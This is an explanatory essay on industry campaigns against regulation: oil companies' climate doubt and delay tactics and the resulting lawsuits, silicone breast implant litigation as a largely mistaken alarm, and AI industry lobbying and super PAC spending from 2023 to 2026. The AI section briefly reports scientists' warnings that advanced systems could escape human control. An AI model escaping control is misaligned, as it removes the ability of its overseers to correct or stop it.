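The advertisements probably changed fewer minds than their sponsors hoped, because the Senate had already taken its position. On 25 July 1997, before the main campaign began, it voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The senators opposed signing any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that bound rich countries without also setting commitments for developing countries in the same period. Senators who wanted climate action voted for it too, some of them hoping to strengthen the negotiators' position. President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. In notes prepared that year for a meeting with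 the Global Climate Coalition, State Department officials credited the group's input as part of the reason.

By then the science had become harder to dispute, and several members had left the coalition, including BP, Shell and Ford. The petroleum institute nevertheless convened a group in 1998, with people from Exxon, Chevron and several think tanks, to plan a new campaign. The group wrote that it would achieve "victory" when recognition of uncertainties became part of the "conventional wisdom". It also wanted supporters of Kyoto to seem out of touch with reality. The New York Times reported on the draft plan that April, and it is unclear how much of it was carried out. Its aims resemble those in the tobacco memo on selling doubt, though the group may have thought the uncertainties were real.

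The United States set its first federal limits on greenhouse gases, for new cars, in 2010, 31 years after the Academy's 1979 report. Some other governments acted sooner; Finland taxed carbon in 1990.

### Forecasts that counted only the costs

To resist climate rules, the industry not only denied the science but also, Franta found, paid for predictions that the rules would be ruinously expensive. From the 1990s to the 2010s, petroleum companies and their allies repeatedly hired the same small group of economic consultants, whose models inflated the costs of climate policies and ignored the benefits. Politicians and newspapers often presented the results as independent.

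An honest calculation can mislead if it leaves out the benefits of a policy. Suppose a limit on emissions would cost the economy $100 billion a year and prevent $150 billion of damage from heat, floods and dirty air. An economist who models only the cost will correctly report a loss of $100 billion, although the country would be $50 billion better off. If the model also assumes that clean energy will stay expensive, the estimated loss will be larger.

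In 1993 the petroleum institute commissioned a study from the consultants attacking President Clinton's proposed energy tax, and the consultants' work featured again in the fight over the Kyoto Protocol. When President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, he said the agreement could lead to the loss of 2.7 million jobs by 2025. The figure came from a study by the consultancy NERA for two business groups. NERA then pointed out that the study was not a cost-benefit analysis of the agreement and left out the benefits of lower emissions.

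Franta's history is good evidence of how the estimates entered politics, but weaker evidence of how far paid economists in general lean towards their clients. He followed one group of economists and did not compare a sample of funded and unfunded forecasts, so his history does not give a rate of bias, unlike the studies of tobacco and drug research.

### Delay without denial

By the 2010s few large oil companies disputed that people were warming the planet. In 2020 William Lamb and colleagues listed twelve "discourses of climate delay", arguments that accept the problem and still lead to doing little about it. They sorted them into four groups:

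| Group | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Someone else should act first | Individuals should change their habits; our emissions are tiny beside other people's; other countries will take advantage of our restraint |
| Small changes are enough | New technology will solve it; we already have ambitious targets; cleaner fossil fuels are part of the answer; incentives work better than rules |
| Action will do harm | The poor will pay for it; it will destroy people's way of life; no policy should pass until it is perfect |
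| It is too late | Societies cannot change that much; catastrophe is already certain |

Lamb and colleagues accept that many of these arguments contain some truth and that people can make them in good faith. A carbon tax, for example, does hit poor households hard unless the government returns the money. The list is therefore useful for seeing how an argument can slow action, but not for judging any one speaker's motives.

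Court cases sometimes reveal companies' motives. For years ExxonMobil advertised its research on making fuel from algae, an example of relying on new technology. Massachusetts, which is suing the company for deceiving consumers, took sworn testimony from Joseph Weissman, a scientist on the programme. Regunberg (2026), a critic of the company, reports in *New documents show just how much Exxon knew* that Weissman called a press release promising algae fuel at scale "patently false" and added, "I told them so." Regunberg also quotes an internal memo about making consumers believe that ExxonMobil was committed to helping solve climate change. The state chose which passages to file, and no court has yet weighed them. But because they concern a specific product and include testimony from the company's own scientist, ExxonMobil should find them harder to answer than a general accusation of delay.

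### What people could honestly dispute

The scientific question that stayed open longest was how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. The Academy's 1979 range of 1.5 to 4.5°C barely changed for four decades. A country might reasonably adapt and cut emissions slowly if warming were at the bottom of that range, but the same emissions would be very dangerous if it were at the top. In 2021 the United Nations' panel narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. In 1990 an oil company could truthfully have told the public that scientists did not know how bad the warming would be, but not that they had no reason to expect any.

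Economists disagreed even more widely about the value of preventing damage a century away. They usually reduce the value of future losses by a fixed percentage a year, called the discount rate. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used about 1.4 per cent, while William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate, preferred rates of around 4 per cent or more. A trillion dollars of damage in 100 years' time is worth about $250 billion today at 1.4 per cent, but only about $20 billion at 4 per cent. The choice between these rates decides whether large emissions cuts look urgent or wasteful, and the two men disagreed about it even though neither worked for an oil company or doubted the science.

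People also disagree about who should pay. Rich countries emitted most of the extra carbon dioxide in the air, but poorer countries have produced most of the recent growth in emissions. Companies sold the fuel, but their customers burned it and benefited from it. All of these disagreements could have arisen without anyone misleading the public, and courts are now considering the question of who should pay.

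### The lawsuits in late 2026

Dozens of American states, cities, counties and tribes are suing oil companies, mostly for allegedly deceiving the public about climate change. No state or city has won such a case at trial. New York came closest to a result when it accused Exxon of misleading investors about the cost of climate rules, but a judge dismissed the case in December 2019 (Stempel, 2021). That case concerned the company's accounts, not the truth of its statements about the climate.

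The companies' main defence is that federal law preempts the claims against them. In March 2026 Maryland's highest court agreed and threw out suits by Baltimore and two other local governments against 26 companies. It held that the claims also failed under Maryland law. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Maryland Shuts Down Climate-Change Litigation* notes that the top courts of Hawaii and Colorado had recently decided the other way.

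The Colorado case is now at the US Supreme Court, which heard argument on 5 October 2026. Boulder sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018 over local damage from climate change. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that the companies, supported by the Trump administration, argued that the Constitution and the Clean Air Act bar state claims about global emissions. Boulder's lawyer answered that the case was about deception, not emissions. Justice Kavanaugh saw a "wall of precedents" against states in disputes over pollution that crosses their borders. Justice Kagan doubted the constitutional argument, but also suggested that Boulder's claim seemed to depend on excessive emissions.

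Kagan had identified the difficulty in Boulder's case. A smoker can say that she would have quit if she had known the truth, but Boulder has to show that honest advertisements would have led the world to burn less oil, and that this would have reduced the damage in Colorado. The companies also have a difficulty, because they argue that the Clean Air Act blocks state claims even though the Environmental Protection Agency has disavowed its power to regulate greenhouse gases.

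The court had not ruled by early December. It may decide that it took the case too soon, since no Colorado court has reached a final judgment, and Justices Jackson and Thomas both raised that question. Justice Alito's withdrawal from the case also makes a four-four tie possible, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place. Either outcome would let Boulder continue its suit. A clear win for the companies could end many of the other suits. Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, counts more than two dozen similar claims. Republicans in Congress introduced bills in September that would protect the companies whatever the court decides, much as the cigarette labelling laws of the 1960s limited what states could do.

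Some cases are moving forward. In November 2025 a Connecticut court rejected all of Exxon's attempts to strike out that state's consumer fraud suit, so the two sides can now demand each other's documents. In Washington state a judge has set a trial for February 2028 in two tribes' cases, after the companies asked for October 2029, according to Law360's *Oil Titans Denied 2029 Trial Date In Wash. Tribes' Climate Suits*. If these suits survive, they could make the oil industry's files public, as the state lawsuits of the 1990s did with the tobacco industry's. Many of the papers that would show what oil executives believed may never become public if the companies win on preemption.

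## Silicone breast implants: a warning that was largely wrong

Lawyers suing oil companies hope to find company documents that show what executives knew. Lawyers suing the makers of silicone breast implants did find embarrassing documents, and juries who saw them awarded women millions of dollars. But later studies found that the diseases the women had sued over were about as common among women without implants as among women with them.

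Two Texas surgeons developed the implant, a silicone rubber shell filled with silicone gel, and the first woman received a pair in 1962. Dow Corning, half owned by Dow Chemical, became the leading maker. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no power over medical devices until 1976, and then let implants stay on sale without proof that they were safe. According to the FDA's *Timeline of Breast Implant Activities* (2004), the agency proposed stricter control in January 1982, after doctors had published reports of harm. It did not adopt the change until 1988, and gave manufacturers until July 1991 to submit evidence of safety.

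### How the alarm spread

Many of the reports concerned connective-tissue diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis and lupus, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. Each report described only one patient or a few. In *Science on Trial* (1996), an essay published by a free-market think tank, Marcia Angell, an editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, explained why such reports could not show that implants caused disease. About 1 per cent of America's 100 million women had implants, and about 1 per cent had a connective-tissue disease. About 10,000 women would therefore have both by coincidence alone, so doctors who looked for such patients were bound to find them.

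Juries accepted a link between implants and disease before anyone had tested it properly. In 1984 Maria Stern won $1.7 million from Dow Corning in San Francisco, according to Frontline's *Chronology of Silicone Breast Implants*. In December 1990 a television programme presented by Connie Chung brought the subject to a national audience, and Congress held a hearing. Schleiter (2010), in *Silicone Breast Implant Litigation*, notes that the only three scientific experts who testified at the hearing were also paid witnesses for women suing the makers. A year later Mariann Hopkins won $7.3 million from Dow Corning.

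An FDA panel had meanwhile judged the manufacturers' safety data inadequate, but voted unanimously to keep implants available because cancer patients needed them. On 6 January 1992 the FDA (1992) asked surgeons to stop using gel implants while the panel reviewed new documents. On 16 April its commissioner, David Kessler, restricted them. Women rebuilding a breast after cancer could still have them, but women who wanted larger breasts had to join a small trial or choose saline implants. "The manufacturers have not shown these devices to be safe," he said (Los Angeles Times, *FDA to Restrict Cosmetic Silicone Breast Implants*, 1992).

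The makers bore the burden of proof, so the agency took implants off the general market over the kind of uncertainty that had kept leaded petrol on sale. The commissioner stressed that nobody had found the implants dangerous, but many women assumed that the agency had acted because it knew of a serious risk. Dow Corning faced 137 lawsuits at the end of 1991, 3,558 a year later and 12,359 a year after that. In December 1992 a Houston jury awarded Pamela Johnson $25 million from another maker, Bristol-Myers Squibb, for symptoms that her own lawyers and experts conceded amounted to "a bad flu".

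In 1994 the manufacturers agreed to a $4.25 billion settlement, then the largest in a class action. Women did not have to prove that implants had caused their illness. About 440,000 registered, far more than the fund could pay, and in May 1995 Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy protection.

Some of the people who warned about implants had money at stake. Schleiter describes one doctor who treated more than 4,700 women with implants and concluded that the implants had harmed 93 per cent of them. Lawyers had referred over 90 per cent of his patients. Other doctors who treated women with implants prescribed a cancer drug, or treatments meant for rare blood and immune disorders, at up to $40,000 a patient. These treatments exposed women who did not have an implant disease to side effects.

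### The memos

Dan Bolton, Stern's lawyer, had found many of the internal papers in a Dow Corning storage area. The court sealed them after her trial, and the FDA did not see them until Bolton handed some over in December 1991. Two months later the company released hundreds of pages.

In 1977 a company official wrote that ruptures were "still recurring at an inordinate rate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Data Raises New Concerns on Breast Implant Safety*. Time's *Silicone Blues* reported that a salesman's 1980 memo compared the decision to sell a questionable batch with "the Pinto gas tank", a reference to a Ford notorious for catching fire in collisions, and that a congressional committee had asked for a criminal investigation. Another sales memo, quoted in SourceWatch's *Beauty and the Breast*, advised salesmen to wash their samples before showing them to doctors, because handling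 made them oily. Dow Corning admitted it had known for 20 years that gel seeped through the shell, but said it did not believe this harmed anyone's health.

The company had tested its products, but only briefly. University of Virginia's *The Dow Corning Corporation*, a teaching case that changes employees' names by agreement with the company, describes the launch of a softer gel in 1975. The company's chemists saw no need for more tests because the gel contained the same ingredients as the old one in different proportions. Its biologists disagreed and asked for a 90-day study in rabbits and a shorter one in monkeys. The company agreed, but later cut the rabbit study to 80 days to save time. The rabbits showed only mild inflammation, which faded. In the monkeys, an even softer experimental gel moved from where it had been placed, and the company ruled out gels that soft. The company did more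 testing than the law then required, but 80 days was very short for a product that women would carry in their bodies for decades.

The papers resemble the tobacco companies' files in tone, and they show a company that put speed ahead of safety. Chemists at R.J. Reynolds had written that the evidence against cigarettes was overwhelming, but Angell found nothing in Dow Corning's papers to show that implants were dangerous to the rest of the body. The company knew little about whether they were. The papers were much better evidence about ruptures and leaks, which their writers had seen for themselves.

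Dow Corning's side also used some of the catalogued industry tactics. Before the FDA panel met in November 1991, the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller drew up a plan to use doctors and patients as spokespeople and to keep looking for a celebrity to join them. The plan's first message was that implants are safe. That claim turned out to be mostly right about immune disease, but in 1991 nobody had the evidence to support it.

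### What the studies found

After the restriction, the manufacturers began paying for research they could have done years earlier. The first large study came from the Mayo Clinic in June 1994. In *Risk of Connective-Tissue Diseases and Other Disorders After Breast Implantation*, Gabriel and colleagues (1994) identified all 749 women in Olmsted County, Minnesota, who had received an implant between 1964 and 1991. For each one, they chose two local women of about the same age without implants. They then searched the medical records of both groups, covering an average of about eight years after the operation or the matching date.

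Five of the women with implants developed one of the connective-tissue diseases, compared with ten of the 1,498 women without them. The second group was twice as large, so the rates were almost identical. The *relative risk*, which is the rate among women with implants divided by the rate among the others, was 1.06. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.34 to 2.97, so the study could not rule out a doubling of the risk. Morning stiffness was more common among women with implants, but it was the only one of many symptoms to show a clear difference, and when a study tests many symptoms, one will sometimes differ by chance.

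Two larger studies followed.

| Study | Women with implants | How researchers identified disease | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic, 1994 | 749 | Medical records | 1.06 |
| Nurses' Health Study, 1995 | 1,183 | Questionnaires, then medical records read without knowing who had implants | 0.6 |
| Women's Health Cohort Study, 1996 | 10,830 | Women's own reports | 1.24 |

*Silicone breast implants and the risk of connective tissue diseases*, the nurses' study, found a definite disease in only three of the women with implants. Only the third of these studies suggests harm, and Angell thought publicity could easily explain its result. The researchers sent their questionnaires after the FDA's restriction, when a woman with implants and sore joints had good reason to suspect a connection, and they had not yet checked the diagnoses. If the 24 per cent increase were real, there would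 be about 3,600 more cases among 1.5 million women with implants, which is a small risk for each woman but would matter for public health.

Courts were slow to respond. In October 1995, after the first two studies had appeared, a jury in Reno awarded a woman about $14 million. Judges later began appointing their own experts. In December 1996 a federal judge in Oregon, advised by independent scientists, barred the claim that implants caused disease because it was scientifically invalid. Four experts appointed by Sam Pointer, who oversaw all the federal cases, reached a similar view of the evidence in 1998. By then, Dow Corning had already offered $3.2 billion to settle its cases.

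Congress had asked for its own review, which a committee of 13 scientists carried out. The Institute of Medicine's *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999) covered 17 epidemiological reports on connective-tissue disease and found them remarkably consistent in showing no increase among women with implants. It also found no increase in breast cancer. Some doctors had by then proposed that implants caused a new illness with symptoms such as tiredness and aches. The committee pointed out that having implants was part of the illness's definition, so nobody could check whether women without implants got it too.

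The committee did find a safety problem, damage in and around the breast. Implants often ruptured, or scar tissue tightened painfully around them, and many women needed more surgery. A Dow Corning executive had said in 1992 that reported ruptures never exceeded 0.5 per cent. But the committee noted that doctors had no reliable way to detect ruptures in a representative sample of women, so a count of reports would miss many ruptures.

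Diana Zuckerman, who leads the National Center for Health Research and is a long-standing critic of implants, objected to the reassuring half of the review. She wrote in *When The Subject is Breast Implants, How Much Information is Enough?* (1999) that manufacturers or plastic surgeons had helped fund almost all of the 17 studies. Zuckerman and Lieberman (2005), in *What Does the Institute of Medicine Report Say*, added that many were too small to detect rare diseases. The first objection is reasonable given the funding effect, and the court's experts do not fully answer it because they read largely the same studies. But a bias of the size usual in drug research would more easily hide a small risk than the large one juries had assumed. Combining studies helps with the second objection, and a 2000 analysis of 20 studies still found no association, according to the Johns Hopkins Arthritis Center's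 *Meta-Analysis Shows No Association Between Breast Implants and Connective-Tissue Disease*.

### The return to the market, and a different harm

In 2003 an FDA panel voted nine to six to approve one company's gel implants, but the agency asked for more information. On 17 November 2006 it approved two companies' implants on condition that they run one of the largest follow-up studies it had ever required for a device, according to The Gray Sheet's *Silicone Breast Implant Approvals Conditioned On Huge Postmarket Studies*. Zuckerman said that a woman who lived another 25 years would need her implants removed at least once.

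Those follow-up studies partly reopened the question of whether implants cause disease. In 2018 researchers at the MD Anderson Cancer Center analysed data on almost 100,000 women and reported higher rates of several rare diseases among those with silicone implants. The National Center for Health Research welcomed the result, but the FDA disagreed with the conclusion, partly because many women had dropped out and the two manufacturers had collected their data differently. The finding is a reason to keep studying rare diseases, but it does not support the claim that implants had made tens of thousands of women ill.

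Implants did turn out to cause one serious disease, though it played little part in the 1992 dispute. Some implants have a rough, textured shell, meant to stop scar tissue from tightening around them. In 1997 doctors reported that a woman had developed anaplastic large-cell lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells, beside her implant. By January 2011 the FDA knew of about 60 such cases worldwide, among the five to ten million women who had implants.

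The sixty case reports of this cancer were strong evidence because the cancer is so rare. It otherwise occurs in the breast in only about 3 in 100 million women a year, so ten million women followed for ten years would produce about three cases by coincidence. The reports of arthritis were nearly worthless as evidence because arthritis is common, and coincidence could account for thousands of women with both implants and arthritis.

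In July 2019 the FDA counted 573 cases of the lymphoma and 33 deaths. Allergan had made the implants in 481 of the cases, and at the agency's request it recalled its Biocell textured implants worldwide. France had banned several textured models that April. Estimates of the risk for women with textured implants ranged from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 30,000. The 1992 restriction would not have protected them, because the lymphoma also occurs with textured implants filled with salt water, which had stayed on sale. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine's committee had listed texturing among the improvements to implants, but it had also complained that makers introduced new designs with little or no prior testing.

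### How common are false alarms?

Hansen and Tickner, who confirmed only four of 88 alleged false alarms, left breast implants undecided. They looked first for reviews by international expert bodies, then for national ones, and searched the journals only if they found neither. On immune disease, the implant case seems to come close to meeting their test for a false alarm. The FDA had acted, and the American committee, a British panel and the court's experts had all found no convincing evidence of harm. But the ruptures were real, so Hansen and Tickner might also have put the case in their category for critics who looked at one danger and ignored another.

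Someone else could classify other cases differently too. Hansen and Tickner list monosodium glutamate, the flavour enhancer, as a real risk, although the FDA classes it as generally safe. They acknowledge that such decisions are partly subjective, and they published the category they gave each case so that others could repeat the classification. These decisions matter because many cases are undecided. Of the 64 cases not excluded for other reasons, false alarms would make up 6 per cent if every undecided danger proved real, and 56 per cent if every one proved false.

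Another problem is that Hansen and Tickner took most of their cases from a few books, mostly by critics of regulation, though they also searched for terms such as "health scares" and interviewed experts. The critics wanted examples of over-reaction, so their lists should contain more false alarms than a fair sample of warnings would. That bias strengthens Hansen and Tickner's view that false alarms are rare. But the same critics also listed acid rain and the thinning of the ozone layer, so they were not very good at recognising false alarms and may have missed some.

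The review leaves out scares that no regulator acted on, so it also excludes Bendectin, a morning sickness drug. Its maker withdrew it in 1983 after lawsuits blamed it for birth defects, a link that later research did not support. Lawsuits also did much of the damage in the implant case. A count of mistaken regulations could include the FDA's restriction on implants but would still leave out Dow Corning's bankruptcy.

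Hansen and Tickner suggest that over-regulation may do less lasting harm than ignored warnings because governments can correct it quickly. Gel implants, however, stayed restricted for 14 years, seven of them after the Institute of Medicine's review. Women could still choose saline implants during that time. To measure how often warnings prove false, someone would have to record them before their outcomes are known and follow them for decades.

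## AI, 2023 to 2026: the campaign against new rules

The gravest warnings about AI concern systems more capable than any now in use. Since 2023 many scientists, including some who build AI, have warned that such systems could help people make biological weapons, carry out devastating cyberattacks or escape human control. Nobody can yet test these warnings the way researchers could test the warning about breast implants, by comparing women with and without them. Several American states have tried to write rules in response to the warnings.

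The main opponents of new AI rules are investors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, some AI developers, the chip maker Nvidia and, since 2025, the White House. They argue their case openly, but their private beliefs are harder to establish because few of their internal papers have become public.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill covered only very large models, those that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and report dangerous incidents to the state within 72 hours. They would also have to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack costing at least $500 million. The state's attorney general could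 sue if they failed and people were hurt.

Some investors warned that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how others might misuse their models. Wiener replied that the penalty applied only to people who knowingly lied to the state, and legislators later removed it. Critics also predicted that the bill would crush start-ups, though hardly any start-up could spend $100 million on training one model. Their concern about *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, was stronger. Many small companies and universities build on these models, and a large developer might stop releasing them if it could be liable for what strangers did with them.

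OpenAI told Wiener in August that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic, a rival developer, asked for changes, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill by large margins.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that a rule based on a model's size could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI's capabilities.

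### "The evidence is too thin"

Newsom's objection is a fair version of the argument from evidence. In 2024 no AI system had caused a disaster of the kind the bill described. Rules written before anyone understands a danger can also use the wrong measure. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computing, so a threshold of 10^26 calculations covers fewer dangerous models each year.

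The reply is that much of the missing evidence would have come from the bill's own audits and incident reports. Stephen Casper and other computer scientists have made a similar point about demands for evidence in AI policy generally. The harm might also arrive all at once. Lead and cigarettes injured people for decades while scientists counted the cases, but a regulator who waits for the first engineered epidemic will be too late to prevent it. An American court accepted in the 1976 *Ethyl* case that a government may act on a significant risk before anyone proves harm.

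It also matters whether a demand for evidence ends. For about forty years, Robert Kehoe demanded proof that leaded petrol was harmful. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on the day of his veto. They published the California report on frontier AI in June 2025, and that September he signed a new law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Newsom's appeal to evidence therefore looks honest, though the year's delay also gave opponents a much weaker law, without the vetoed bill's mandatory audits or its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

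Developers hold most of the evidence that regulators would need. They run most of the tests on unreleased models, choose the outsiders who may also test them, and decide what to publish. They also fund a good deal of academic work. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes industry-sponsored doctorates, joint grant programmes, and posts that let scholars draw a company salary while publishing under a university's name. Independent researchers often can't do critical work without the companies' computers and data. Large technology companies also sponsor the main conferences on the harms of algorithms, including the one that published Birhane and colleagues' paper. These ties give companies many chances to bias research, but they don't show how much companies have biased it. Barnes and Bero could measure the effect of funding on passive smoking research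 because they had a large set of reviews on one clear question, and research on AI risk has no such set.

### What companies tell regulators

If AI companies were closely copying the tobacco industry, we might expect them to flood regulators with their own studies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines one place where that could happen. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from anyone, and consider them before deciding. The paper covers 40 proposals and requests for information that concerned AI and led to a published government response. These drew 13,698 comments. The researchers removed attachments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and some other material, which left 2,664.

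They then checked a language model's work against more than 100 comments they had marked up by hand, and used the model to pick out every source that a commenter cited. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal citations, government documents and websites, and grouped the commenters by the kind of organisation they belonged to.

For comments of the same length, universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law than businesses did. All kinds of commenters cited their own work, but a small cluster of organisations accounted for over half of the self-citations. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information.

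That is a useful correction to the simplest version of the tobacco comparison, but a company with a good relationship with an agency can also make its case in a meeting, and no docket will record what was said. Citation counts also measure only what regulators received, and not whether it persuaded them. Tran and colleagues describe earlier research on other subjects that found well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. Another study they discuss, of 854 federal rules, found that agencies left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the times they cited a comment. An agency may cite a comment mainly to show a court that it has read it.

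### Stopping the states

With no federal law on advanced AI, the states became the main source of rules, and the industry's allies in Congress tried to preempt them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, had objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

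There is a reasonable case for a single national rule. A model is the same product in Texas as in California, and a developer that has to satisfy the strictest state will tend to apply that state's rules everywhere. If that state is California, its legislators would be making policy for people who cannot vote for them. Complying with fifty sets of requirements also costs a small company proportionately more than a large one. That case does not support the 2025 provision, which would have removed the states' rules without putting any federal ones in their place. When Congress blocked stronger state warnings on cigarettes in 1965, it still required manufacturers to print a mild one.

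A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed late that year. On 11 December President Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also tied some federal broadband money to whether states had laws that his administration considered burdensome. A president can sue a state or withhold some grants but cannot repeal its laws by order, so Birhane and colleagues overstate the order's effect when they describe it as banning state regulation. Later that month, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to report safety incidents.

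### The super PACs

The preemption campaign also had money for elections. A *super PAC* is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with the candidates it helps. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, August 2025) reported that a new super PAC, Leading the Future, had amassed $100 million and aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation. It was modelled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily in 2024 to punish critics and reward supporters in both parties.

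The super PAC Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors.

A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to support stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to its associated non-profit, Public First Action, in February 2026 and announced another $20 million in July (Reuters, *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, 2026). Anthropic stipulated that its money must not be spent on elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network's super PAC side (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026).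 The restriction is weaker than it seems, because a gift that pays for a group's lobbying can free other donors' money for campaigns. Public First Action also announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026).

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts total giving by AI companies and their leading figures at over $180 million and compares it with spending by oil and drug companies. The center, which campaigns for limits on election spending, treats the donors as one industry buying the policies it wants. That description fits Leading the Future reasonably well, but it fits less well when the industry's two largest networks spend against each other, as they did in the most expensive race.

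In the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to keep Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, out of Congress. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge, working from federal records, puts the two sides' total at $21.3 million, but on either count it was over two-fifths of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not gain Leading the Future an ally.

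By November, AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, calculates that $50.2 million of it helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. This split is a weaker guide to the industry's politics than it appears, because the Democratic total includes spending both for and against Bores.

The table gives some of the races where the money went, mostly from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

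| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's allies: $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
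| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, Republican, in his primary | Ricketts won |

The South Carolina figure is Stan's; White counts nearly $4.1 million. Annie Andrews, who ran against Graham, had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also links the Democrats' victories partly to anger about data centres. But the Democrats won control of Congress, which means many Republicans would have lost with or without AI money, and it is hard to say how many votes the issue changed.

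Most of Leading the Future's own general election spending, about $10 million, went to seats that were already safe. White calls this a strategy of backing winners, which rewards friendly politicians and raises the share of endorsed candidates who win. A super PAC that advertises a high success rate may therefore have influenced very few results. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to an AI super PAC* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman had by then told staff he did not plan to give it a second $25 million, calling it "so much of a distraction". In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

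The money may have had an effect even where the spenders lost elections. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reported that the aim was to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores may decide to avoid working on AI rules, and election results would not show that effect.

### "China will win"

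At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". There is a stronger case for taking China seriously than there was for fearing Concorde. Chinese companies build powerful models, so they will undoubtedly go ahead. AI has military uses, and a country that fell well behind might lose much more than airliner sales. Some of the harms also cross borders, as the damage from CFCs did. If an attacker can download a Chinese model to write a computer virus, rules on American models will not protect the victims.

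These points support keeping ahead of China, but they count against a particular rule only if it would use up much of the lead. If an American developer is six months ahead and a new law adds a month of testing before each release, its lead shrinks once, to five months, provided it keeps building the next model while it tests the last. A rule that stopped development for a year would eliminate the lead. Opponents of SB 1047 rarely said which of these rules they thought the bill resembled, though they could fairly argue that small burdens add up when many states impose them.

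China also regulates AI. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. Much of the assessment concerns political content, so it is no model for a democracy, but it shows that a country can require checks on developers and still have a strong industry. American restraint might also influence Chinese policy. Rich countries acted first under the Montreal Protocol, and nobody can say that Beijing would refuse a similar bargain on AI until someone seriously offers one.

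Access to chips affects the AI race with China more directly than state safety laws do. AI developers need large numbers of advanced processors, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Nvidia, which makes most of them, has argued against those limits, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let it sell China a more powerful chip than it could before. That decision should alarm anyone who opposes safety testing because China might catch up.

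Nvidia also organised a public letter in favour of open-weight models in July 2026. People who want American companies to release such models often argue that programmers around the world will otherwise build on Chinese ones. That is a serious argument, and Nvidia would profit if it succeeded, since people who download models need chips to run them. But open releases are the hardest to reverse, because nobody can recall the copies.

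### September 2026: "a HOAX"

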